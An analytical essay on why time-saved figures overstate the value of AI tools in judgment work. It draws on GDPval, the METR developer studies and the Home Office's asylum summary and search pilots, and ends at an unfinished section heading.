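# Why time-saved metrics mislead when evaluating AI support for judgment tasks

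## What does it mean to say that AI saved time on a judgment task?

Organisations that try out an AI tool often report how much time it saved their staff. They time the same kind of work with and without the tool, or ask people to estimate the difference, and managers use the result to argue for giving the tool to everyone. That is reasonable enough for much office work. But in diagnosis, asylum decisions, court review or military planning, the value of the work lies in getting the decision right, which time saved does not measure.

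*Counting the Bandages*, by independent researcher Lijo (2026), describes two imaginary analysts who use the same AI model to write a one-page brief that draws on the filings of three companies. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst compares the AI's draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Measured by time alone, the first analyst saved 56 minutes and the second saved 84.

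The quick analyst saved 84 minutes (93% of the unaided time) and the careful analyst saved 56 (62%), but the quick analyst's brief contains two wrong figures that someone else may later have to deal with. Lijo argues that the quick analyst has saved nothing yet and has only shifted 28 minutes of work to whoever finds the mistakes. That is slightly too strong, since the time stays saved if nobody ever relies on those figures, but we can't know whether anyone will from the six minutes the quick analyst spent.

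"AI saved time" can mean that the measured time was shorter, which Lijo calls the stopwatch view. It can also mean that one whole way of working, followed until someone uses the result, took less time than another, which Lijo calls the ledger view. The ledger view requires more because half of the comparison is something nobody saw, the same analyst writing the same brief without AI.

### Work that is hard to check

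Lijo's brief is an easy case in one respect, because anyone who has the filings can look up the right figure. A judgment task is work in which a person weighs incomplete or conflicting evidence to reach a decision that could be wrong and that affects someone. For example, a caseworker has to decide whether to believe an asylum seeker's account without a document that gives the answer.

By comparison, a mathematical result from July 2026 was hard to find but quick to check. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with the AI model Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a notorious claim about when a polynomial map has an inverse. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao calls the verification extremely quick. A reader computes one determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and then confirms that the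 map sends three different points to the same place. Tao thinks a brute-force search for the map would very probably have failed. As Monash Lens points out in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the formula fits into a single social media post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to verify. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, produced a computer-checked proof dated the day of the announcement.

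If AI saves a mathematician months on a problem whose answer can be checked conclusively in minutes, the saving is real. Judgment tasks seldom allow such a check. To check a summary of a long asylum interview properly, a caseworker has to read the interview itself, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Even an accurate summary doesn't establish whether the claimant is telling the truth. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the evidence on AI in British civil, family and administrative justice, the legal scholar Holli Sargeant (2026) observes that legal data rarely contains "ground truth", meaning a known right answer against which to mark a decision.

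Nearly every judgment task has parts that anyone can check, such as a date, a citation or a dose, and a tool may safely save time on those parts. But the time saved is misleading when someone uses it as a measure of the whole task.

### Forms of AI decision support

AI decision support summarises, searches, drafts or recommends while a person remains responsible for the decision. For example, in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a tax dispute over the disclosure of documents in Britain's First-tier Tribunal, Judge Christopher McNall used AI to summarise the parties' documents. According to Legal Futures, in *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*, he satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate, did not use AI for legal research, and described the weighing of the arguments as "entirely mine".

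Search tools find material for the person who decides. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, gave its Asylum Policy Search tool to every caseworker deciding claims. Drafting tools write a first version of a document. Clinicians in English hospitals and surgeries increasingly use "AI scribes", which record a consultation and generate the notes. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) reviews the research on them. Recommendation tools go furthest, because they propose a decision. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes its authors' work on AI that proposes treatments for intensive care patients. Clinicians found its proposals largely at odds with what they expected.

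A summary that puts some facts up front and leaves others out shapes what every later reader weighs, as Sargeant argues. A judge can therefore do all the deciding and still work from the wrong selection of facts, so summaries are not necessarily the safest of these uses. McNall's account relies on separating the summary from the decision, though he did check.

Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that the AI's task is usually only part of what the person is trying to do. Researchers often reduce a clinical decision to the part the AI performs, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, and record whether the doctor agrees. In practice, a doctor may follow only part of a recommendation, or may respond to a doubtful one by ordering a test, which may help the patient even if the AI was wrong. Timing only the diagnosis would miss both the time the test takes and any benefit to the patient.

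### What a fair comparison needs

Any claim of time saved needs a baseline, which is the time the same task takes without AI. In Lijo's example, the baseline is the 90 minutes of working by hand. The evaluator has to time both ways of working from when the worker receives the task to when they hand over the result. An evaluator who starts timing when the AI's draft appears leaves out the time spent writing the request and waiting for the answer.

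The baseline contains mistakes too, because people working without AI misread files and get tired. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worries about errors in AI records of social workers' meetings. But in *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) accepts that the tools may produce records as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. Ignoring errors in AI-assisted work would be misleading, but comparing it with perfect work would be just as misleading.

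Checking time is the time a person spends verifying what the AI produced. Most of the gap between Lijo's analysts comes from checking and from fixing the errors it uncovers, and similar gaps appear in practice. The institute's researchers talked to social workers and to the people who buy and evaluate these tools across 17 local authorities. Parker reports that some social workers spent a few minutes checking an AI record while others spent hours, and that they described catching serious errors, including false reports of suicidal ideation. A single time-saved figure for the tool would average over people who were using it in quite different ways.

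Checking AI output can also take up all the time saved. Sargeant describes a Hertfordshire police pilot in which AI wrote witness statements. The statements lacked coherence, contained invented material and sounded too formal, and correcting them cancelled out any time gained.

An escaped error is a mistake still present when the worker hands over the finished work. The quick analyst's brief has two. Evaluators need to compare how many errors escape with AI and how many escape without it. AI can reduce the number by catching mistakes the worker would have missed. If AI-assisted work is faster but less accurate, someone has to weigh the time saved against the additional mistakes. Lijo wants evaluators to report the break-even error cost, which is the cost per additional mistake at which the errors cancel out the benefit of the time saved.

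One reason people let an AI's errors through is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. But someone who skips the check because the tool is rarely wrong and its mistakes are easy to undo may be making a sensible choice. Someone who trusts the tool too much would behave the same way, so to tell the two apart an evaluator has to know how often the tool is wrong and how serious its errors are, and working times don't measure either. Policy in the British courts treats human oversight as the main safeguard against AI mistakes, yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a deployed tool in the UK that examined whether the oversight works.

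When workers choose when to use an AI tool, their reasons for choosing may also affect how long the work takes. Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide which workers or cases get the AI. Some of the social workers in Parker's account prefer not to use AI transcription with certain families or in certain settings. If those are the difficult cases, the AI-assisted cases will look quicker even if the tool saves no time.

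In most randomized trials, each case is handled once, either with AI or without it, so nobody observes how long the same case would have taken the other way. As Lijo notes, such a trial can therefore establish the average time saved across many cases, but not the time saved on a particular one. A caseworker who says the tool saved her half an hour on this morning's claim is guessing how long the claim would have taken without it.

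To count escaped errors, an evaluator can use a blind audit, in which auditors review finished work without knowing whether the worker used AI. They need to see work from both AI-assisted and unaided workers, because if they search only the AI-assisted files, they will certainly find mistakes but have nothing to compare them with. If auditors miss the same share of mistakes in both groups, the measured difference shrinks, but Lijo points out that this cannot create a difference where none exists. Auditors will skew the result, however, if they catch some kinds of mistake more easily than others and the two groups tend to make different kinds. For example, auditors may easily spot an invented citation but rarely notice that a decision-maker has underrated a witness.

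### Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting

Lijo counts every mistake alike, which suits a brief full of figures. But many judgment tasks end in a yes or a no, and the two possible mistakes harm different people. A caseworker can grant asylum to someone who does not qualify, or refuse someone who does. A doctor can treat a healthy patient, or send a sick one home. The wrongly refused refugee may go back to persecution, while a wrongful grant harms the state and public confidence in the system.

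A single error rate can hide a shift from wrongful grants to wrongful refusals. Suppose unaided caseworkers get ten decisions in every hundred wrong, with five wrongful grants and five wrongful refusals. With AI summaries, they still get ten wrong, but one is a wrongful grant and nine are wrongful refusals, so four more people in every hundred cases are denied protection they had a right to. This could happen if the summaries tended to leave out small details that supported claimants' stories.

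The two kinds of mistake also don't come to light equally often. Claimants have good reason to appeal when the state wrongly refuses them, but no reason to report that it wrongly accepted them. In medicine, an illness that a doctor missed can come back, while a patient who had needless treatment appears to recover and nobody looks again. Complaints and appeals are therefore a poor substitute for an audit.

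### Why time comes first

Time is easy to measure. Software can log when a caseworker opened and closed a file, or caseworkers can report their time in a survey at the end of the week. Every case has a figure by the time the pilot ends. Sargeant says efficiency dominates the research on AI in justice because such measures are "the most amenable to quantification". There is much weaker evidence on whether the same tools help the system meet people's legal needs fairly and reliably.

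Errors are harder to measure than working time. If serious errors are rare, a pilot needs many cases to count them. Suppose three decisions in a hundred contain a serious mistake. A pilot with a hundred cases in each group then has 200 working times but only about six mistakes, and one or two more in either group could reverse the finding. Errors are also open to dispute, because two competent judges can read the same evidence differently without either making a mistake. And they surface late, often after the work has passed to someone else. Sargeant gives the example of a transcription error that enters the record, where later proceedings may treat it as authoritative. If a triage tool fails to recognise a legal problem, the error may go unrecorded, because the person never reaches the lawyer who would have noticed it.

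Of the 45 tools that Sargeant mapped, in use or in development, only seven have a public evaluation. Health care has more studies, but they often leave out the quality of care. Shand and Morris report that research on AI scribes consistently finds that clinicians spend less time writing notes, but that most evaluators measure only the time saved. Far fewer measure safety or patients' experience, and those who do often devise their own measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

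Minutes saved can also be added up in a way that mistakes cannot. In October 2026 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, published *Productivity improvement*, a case study of Justice Transcribe, software that records notes of probation officers' meetings. Scottish Legal News reported in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* that the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. A department can put a number like that into a business case. There is no comparable unit for a misheard sentence in one offender's file, and the error may not matter until somebody relies on the file.

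## How are time-saved figures produced, and how far can they be trusted?

Any total of hours saved is based on measurements, or guesses, of how long individual pieces of work took. An evaluator can ask the workers, read the times from software logs, or have someone time the work as it happens. Asking is cheapest, and many government pilots rely on it. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but they record how long a file was open, which may include breaks and will miss time spent thinking about the case away from the screen. Timing the work directly is more accurate, but it is expensive, so it usually covers few cases, and people may work differently when they know someone is timing them.

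A published figure may mix these methods. It also depends on whose time the evaluator counts, how much of the job they include, which tasks they compare and how they average the results. Any of these choices can make a large saving small, and some can turn it into a loss.

### The machine's time and the worker's

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real work. Other professionals then compared AI and human results on 220 of them without knowing which was which. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that this counted only the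 time the model spends generating its answer and left out the human oversight a real workplace needs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to include human time in the comparison. It estimates that an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of its 220 tasks without AI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was 90 times faster, producing a draft in about 4.5 minutes. The experts reported their own times, which other professionals then checked, whereas a computer logged GPT-5's.

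But somebody has to read a legal brief before filing it. The grading software's logs show that experts took 109 minutes on average to review a draft, and they rated GPT-5's draft better than the human expert's work 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore imagine an expert who asks for one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough, which happens 61% of the time. On average that takes

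4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

and 404 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.12. So the expert works 1.12 times faster and saves about 44 minutes, or 11%. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough needs about 2.6 drafts on average, and finishes 1.39 times faster than by hand.

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for three other OpenAI models. A number below 1 means the expert would be slower with the model than without it.

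| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed, counting drafting only | Speed with one draft, then by hand | Speed with repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert would have finished sooner without GPT-4o because too few of its drafts were good enough, even though it appears to save the most time when only drafting is counted. Large multiples also exaggerate differences. On a task that takes an expert nearly seven hours, going from 90 times faster to 327 times faster saves only about three more minutes.

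These calculations are rough. They probably understate the time saved, because they assume that the expert starts again from nothing. When experts re-examined the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version, they most often judged them usable but weaker. The calculations also leave out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing the expert's own work. On the other hand, they assume that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and they leave out the harm done by a serious mistake that gets through.

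Lijo drops the assumption about starting again and calculates the most the expert could gain. If every draft were usable as it stood, the expert would still spend 4.5 minutes waiting and 109 minutes reviewing, so the speedup would be 404 ÷ 113.5 ≈ 3.56. In this way of working, GPT-5 therefore makes the expert between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster.

The upper limit is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from 1960s computer design. The part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. Here reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand, so even with perfect, instant drafts, the expert can work at most about 3.7 times faster (1 ÷ 0.27).

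Better drafts bring an expert closer to this limit of 3.7, but only quicker reviewing can raise it. OpenAI later said GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval results more than 11 times as fast as experts. That is a much smaller multiple than GPT-5's, although experts judged GPT-5.2's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported 84.9%. If an expert could use that share of drafts, and each arrived instantly, the expert would work about 2.4 times faster.

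The same arithmetic applies when AI does one step of a judgment task. Suppose a caseworker spends ten hours on an asylum claim, including two hours summarising the interview. A tool that writes the summary in one minute does that step 120 times faster, but saves just under 20% of the total time. If the caseworker then takes an hour to check the summary against the interview, the saving falls to about 10%. An evaluator who times only the AI's step, whether it is summarising an interview or drafting a military plan, will report a much larger saving than the one for the whole task.

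### Asking people how much time they saved

Software development provides good evidence on whether people know how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% before they started, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine learning experts, who had read a detailed description of the experiment, predicted savings of almost 40%.

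The programmers used AI tools from early 2025, which are far behind today's, and they knew their large projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. We can't infer from it whether AI speeds up programmers now, let alone caseworkers. The experiment is relevant here because it compared what people believed with what happened. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran it, knew of no other study that had made this comparison for the same people and the same measure.

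The measured times also came from the programmers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the reports showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings showed 25%. The programmers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken under the other condition, with or without AI.

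Self-reports can be useful if the evaluator asks workers how long each case took. A worker who has just finished a case can answer that roughly, but can only guess how much time AI saved. If some cases are handled without AI, the evaluator can compare the reported times for cases handled with and without it.

The programmers may have felt faster partly because AI changed how they spent their time. The recordings show that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said the work took less effort, though others noticed no difference. Most kept using the AI code editor after the experiment ended, which would be reasonable if it made their work easier, even if not quicker.

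*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake in three experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks were much simpler, and all took less than five minutes without AI. One was to add 27 and 56. In the second experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, while others were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without it. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which was small enough to be due to chance.

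Nearly all of the error was in people's estimates of their time with the chatbot. They predicted that they would need 99 seconds working alone and took 94. With the chatbot, they predicted 43 seconds and took 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. On the easier versions of the tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower.

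Using the chatbot did not correct the mistake. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone. Those who had used it were then more inclined to think it would be faster on easy tasks, and they chose it for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group.

Prompting takes up a much smaller share of a day's casework than of a one-minute task, so we shouldn't expect errors of the same size in an office. But people answering an end-of-pilot survey have just been using the tool, and in this experiment people who had just used it gave less accurate estimates than those who hadn't.

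### Which tasks count

Even an accurate estimate of how long a task would have taken without AI can overstate the saving. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but when METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

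METR suspects that some of the gap comes from people doing extra tasks because AI has made them quick. In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. Building it by hand might have taken days, but nobody would have built it without AI, so those days weren't saved. Caseworkers have less freedom to choose their tasks, but one might run ten extra searches because the search tool is fast. That looks like a saving compared with ten manual searches, even though the caseworker has spent more time on the claim.

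Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew about the earlier experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may not be typical.

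A trial can also understate how much time a tool saves. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that programmers from the original study took 18% less time when they could use AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have been assigned to do them without AI. One programmer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

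The programmers kept the tasks most promising for AI out of the experiment, which made AI look slower than it is. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only applies to the tasks people submit. The bias runs the other way if social workers keep AI away from their most difficult cases.

Some of the newer tools were agents, which work through a task on their own, and programmers often did something unrelated while waiting for them to finish. This also made it harder for programmers to report how long they spent on one task, and METR considers the timings unreliable for those who ran several agents at once. An office whose staff work this way will have the same problem with its timesheets, and logs of open files won't solve it.

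### Which average

Suppose a caseworker handles one short case and one long one, and that we somehow know how long each takes both ways.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time with AI ÷ time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short case | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.5 |
| Long case | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | 0.8 |
| Average | 55 minutes | 47.5 minutes | 1.15 |

The average of the two ratios is 1.15, so by that measure cases take 15% longer with AI. But the average time falls from 55 minutes to 47.5, a ratio of about 0.86, so the work takes 14% less time overall. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the first gives each case equal weight, while the second gives more weight to cases that take longer.

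Lijo recommends the ratio of the averages because it gives the share of total hours saved, which is what managers usually want to know. This ratio can still mislead them about a different caseload. If this caseworker's next hundred cases are nearly all short, they will take longer in total with AI than without it.

Many studies use a third average, the geometric mean, which comes from comparing the logarithms of the times. In the example it is the square root of 1.5 × 0.8, or about 1.10, so by this measure AI makes cases about 10% slower. Becker and colleagues' 19% slowdown is based on a geometric mean. Lijo reanalysed their data using the ratio of the averages and found a 24% slowdown. Both figures correct for the AI group happening to get slightly longer tasks. Becker and colleagues also reported the ratio of the averages without that correction, which shows a 34% slowdown.

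All three numbers come from the same 246 tasks, and all are uncertain because there were only 16 programmers. Becker and colleagues give a range of 2% to 39% for their estimate. Lijo used a method better suited to small groups and got a slightly wider range, which just includes no slowdown. He calculates that an experiment with equally variable times would need about 1,350 tasks, and proportionately more programmers, to detect a 10% difference reliably. A pilot that times a few dozen cases will miss a difference of that size unless the times vary much less.

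None of these averages measures how often AI helped. By Lijo's calculation, the data are consistent with AI having sped up as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. The range is wide because the programmers did each task only once. Suppose two tasks done by hand took two and four hours, and two similar tasks done with AI took one and three. On average, AI saved an hour. If the AI-assisted tasks would also have taken two and four hours by hand, AI may have saved an hour on each. But if the one-hour task would have taken four hours by hand and the three-hour task only two, AI saved three hours on one and added an hour to the other. We can't tell which happened from the recorded times. Asking the same person to do each task twice wouldn't settle it, because they would already know the task the second time.

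## How does a saving found in a pilot become a reason to deploy?

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office piloted two AI tools with caseworkers who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. Ministers have quoted those figures ever since, and all asylum caseworkers now have both tools.

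### What the pilots measured

The Home Office ran the summary pilot in two units over two eight-week phases. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The search pilot ran in two other units, where 50 caseworkers with the tool logged 270 cases and 30 without it logged 214. The department chose all four units because they were available and warns that they may not be typical.

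This is a better design than an end-of-pilot survey, because the Home Office could compare the cases that the two groups logged. But the caseworkers supplied the figures themselves and knew which group they were in. The Home Office doesn't explain how it decided who got the tool. If quicker or keener caseworkers were more likely to get it, that would account for some of the 23 minutes. It also gives no margin of error, and with only 15 people in the comparison group in each phase, a few slow readers could have added several minutes to that group's average.

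The 23 minutes saved is 32% of the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The saving is a much smaller share of the time spent on the whole decision, which also includes researching policy and writing the decision letter. For the imaginary ten-hour claim in the previous section, it would be just under 4%.

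Caseworkers in the pilot also never saw the tool's worst summaries, because technical specialists reviewed every summary first and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The reported saving includes only the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, not the time specialists spent checking summaries. Checking a summary properly means reviewing the transcript, which took caseworkers about 72 minutes. If the specialists spent even 23 minutes on each summary, the Home Office saved no staff time.

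A department could reasonably leave out the review time if it planned to stop reviewing summaries after the pilot. But caseworkers would then get the faulty summaries too, which the pilot didn't test. Removing the faulty summaries may also have made the tool look faster, because if long or confused interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the cases left in the AI group were easier than average.

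### What the quality check could have detected

Reviewers also used Calibre, the department's quality assurance tool, to check a "dip-sample" of decisions from both groups. Similar proportions passed, but the Home Office gives neither the proportions nor the sample size. In its summary of findings, it writes that the tools "did not appear to impact negatively or positively on decision quality". In its conclusion, it states without qualification that the summary tool did not affect quality.

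We can calculate the smallest difference the pilot could have detected under generous assumptions. Suppose that 10% of decisions fail review without AI, and that reviewers checked all 334 and 95 logged cases. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The smallest difference that meets both conditions is roughly

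2.8 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 percentage points. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the gap between the groups would typically stray by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the false-alarm risk, and 0.84, for the power. So the share of failed decisions would have had to double, from about 10% to 20%, before the pilot could reliably show that anything was wrong.

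The same calculation gives about 8 points for the search pilot, or 17 points if reviewers sampled only 50 decisions from each group, which would better fit the term "dip-sample". All these figures are too low, because one caseworker's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 95 decisions by a handful of people provide less information than 95 by different people.

A smaller change could still matter. At the end of 2024, 90,686 asylum cases were awaiting an initial decision. If AI summaries raised the failure rate by five points, about 4,500 more of those decisions would be faulty. The pilot would probably have missed a change of that size in either direction, so "no effect on quality" is little evidence either way. The department also could not wait for appeals to expose wrong decisions, because appeals were taking nearly 50 weeks on average.

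The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is some evidence against blatant misuse, but a caseworker who reads a summary that omits a fact has no reason to notice how the omission influenced them.

The opinion figures are also weaker than they look. The 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often cite, appears to be six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey after the first phase. The Home Office discarded the second survey because it drew only six replies. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool would be two people out of 39.

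The Home Office is open about most of this. It describes the pilots as small, acknowledges that people may misremember, and says it needs a larger sample to judge value for money. It recommends fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and evaluating the tools fully after deployment. The pilots are a good reason to run a larger trial.

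### From the research note to Parliament

On the day the results were published, the asylum minister, Angela Eagle, told the radio station LBC that the tools could cut the time spent on policy searches by nearly half and on summarising by nearly a third, which meant "significant increases in productivity". Donald Campbell reports her remarks in *The Home Office's new "ChatGPT-style" LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, an article for the campaign group Foxglove. The fractions are about right for the two steps, but whether productivity increases depends on how much of a caseworker's job those steps take up and on what happens to the time saved.

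In a press release that day, quoted by EIN, a British immigration law network, the Home Office said the technology could save caseworkers "up to an hour per case". That figure is presumably the sum of the savings from the two pilots, 23 and 37 minutes. But the pilots ran in different units, so neither measured what happens when a caseworker has both tools. Someone who has read a good summary may know better what to search for, or may already have saved some of the time that the search tool would save.

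According to Campbell, the government also told journalists that the summaries would save "44 years of time". If that means working years of about 1,650 hours, it is some 73,000 hours, or roughly 190,000 cases at 23 minutes each or 73,000 cases at an hour each. If it means calendar years, it is over five times as much. A reader can't tell from the figure which is meant, or that it is based on a few hundred logged cases.

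A year later, a member of Parliament asked whether the Home Office had assessed the merits of using AI to process asylum applications. The minister then responsible replied in writing on 24 March, citing the pilots' figures of 23 minutes, 32% and 37 minutes (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). He said the evaluation was public, but did not mention that the pilots were small or that the department had recommended further evaluation.

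Another question was about accuracy and error rates. On 20 April Norris replied with the numbers of logged cases, the 9% of summaries removed and the 23% of users who lacked full confidence. None of these is an error rate for decisions. The case counts come from the comparison of working times, and the 9% refers to summaries that no caseworker in the pilot used. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. That is some reason to trust how the department ran the pilots, but it can't make up for their small size.

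The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation campaigning against the tools, goes beyond the evidence in the other direction. Its *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues, reasonably, that saving time may reduce accuracy, but then concludes that using the model "will not improve accuracy or efficiency". The pilots support that conclusion no better than they support the claim that quality is unaffected, and they provide some evidence that the model does improve efficiency.

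The group also commissioned a legal opinion from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published it in March 2026. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports their conclusion that failing to tell claimants about the AI is likely to be unlawful. In English law, the Tameside duty requires a public body to make reasonable inquiries before it makes a decision. The barristers think the Home Office risks breaching this duty unless it properly investigates how accurate the tools are, how they affect the quality of decisions, and whether it could save the same time without AI.

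The barristers' list is a good account of what the time figures leave out, although it comes from an opinion written for a campaign group and not from a court ruling. The pilots didn't address the last item at all. The Home Office compared AI summaries with no summaries, and not with, for example, a short outline that the interviewer writes at the end of the interview.

The government's main reply is that people still make the decisions. On 28 April Norris told Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Illingworth sees a contradiction, because the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts. He argues that the tool can save that time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the record.

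The summary could save time even if caseworkers still read the full transcript. Caseworkers in the pilot described it as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without missing anything. They might also avoid rereading a transcript they had last opened weeks earlier. But caseworkers would also save time if they skimmed the transcript because they had read the summary, and the logged times would look the same. The government is relying on caseworkers to catch the tool's mistakes by reading the full transcript, but the saving it cites may come from their reading less of it.

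### After the rollout

Caseworkers got the search tool in July 2025. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that the Home Office planned to roll out the summary tool fully by January 2026, but on 20 April Norris said this hadn't happened. The summary tool was operational by 27 April. Norris announced this the next day and said the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in use.

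EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* describes what the group learned about the tools from six months of parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed. They then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed, or 15% of the original 203. The group calls both percentages significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

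Those percentages may not measure the same thing. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. Illingworth found in a Home Office disclosure that, since the rollout, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score for that doesn't make it fail. The new test is therefore more lenient about omissions and may be stricter about usefulness. We can't say the tool has got worse, but there is also no sign that the Home Office fixed the problem that made specialists screen every summary in the pilot.

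Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* also criticises the Home Office for having specialists check just 0.3% of the summaries generated. That percentage relies on an estimate of about 70,000 cases over the four months, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it generated. The low percentage is also a less serious problem than it sounds. If the department picked the 203 checked summaries at random, they are enough to put the failure rate after second review between about 10% and 20%, however many summaries there were.

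More importantly, nobody screens the rest. If one summary in seven is unfit for use and the department produced one for each of 70,000 cases in four months, caseworkers received about 10,000 bad summaries. Many will have done no harm because the caseworker read the transcript and noticed, but the Home Office has published nothing that shows how many. Illingworth reports that the Home Office's mandatory quality check covers whether caseworkers read the evidence but not the summary itself, and that the inbox for reporting faulty summaries received seven reports in those four months.

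Oversight of the search tool has weakened. In April Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

The saved minutes have not produced faster decisions overall either. According to the Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools may not be the cause, since staffing, policy and the mix of claims can also change these figures. But a claim waits in a queue for much longer than a caseworker spends reading the transcript, so cutting 23 minutes of reading will barely shorten the wait unless caseworkers use the time to decide more claims.

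The borders inspectorate may look into the tools. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics. In 2025 the inspectorate described one tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied". A Home Office spokesperson repeated that caseworkers make the decisions, and said the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout.

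### From minutes to money

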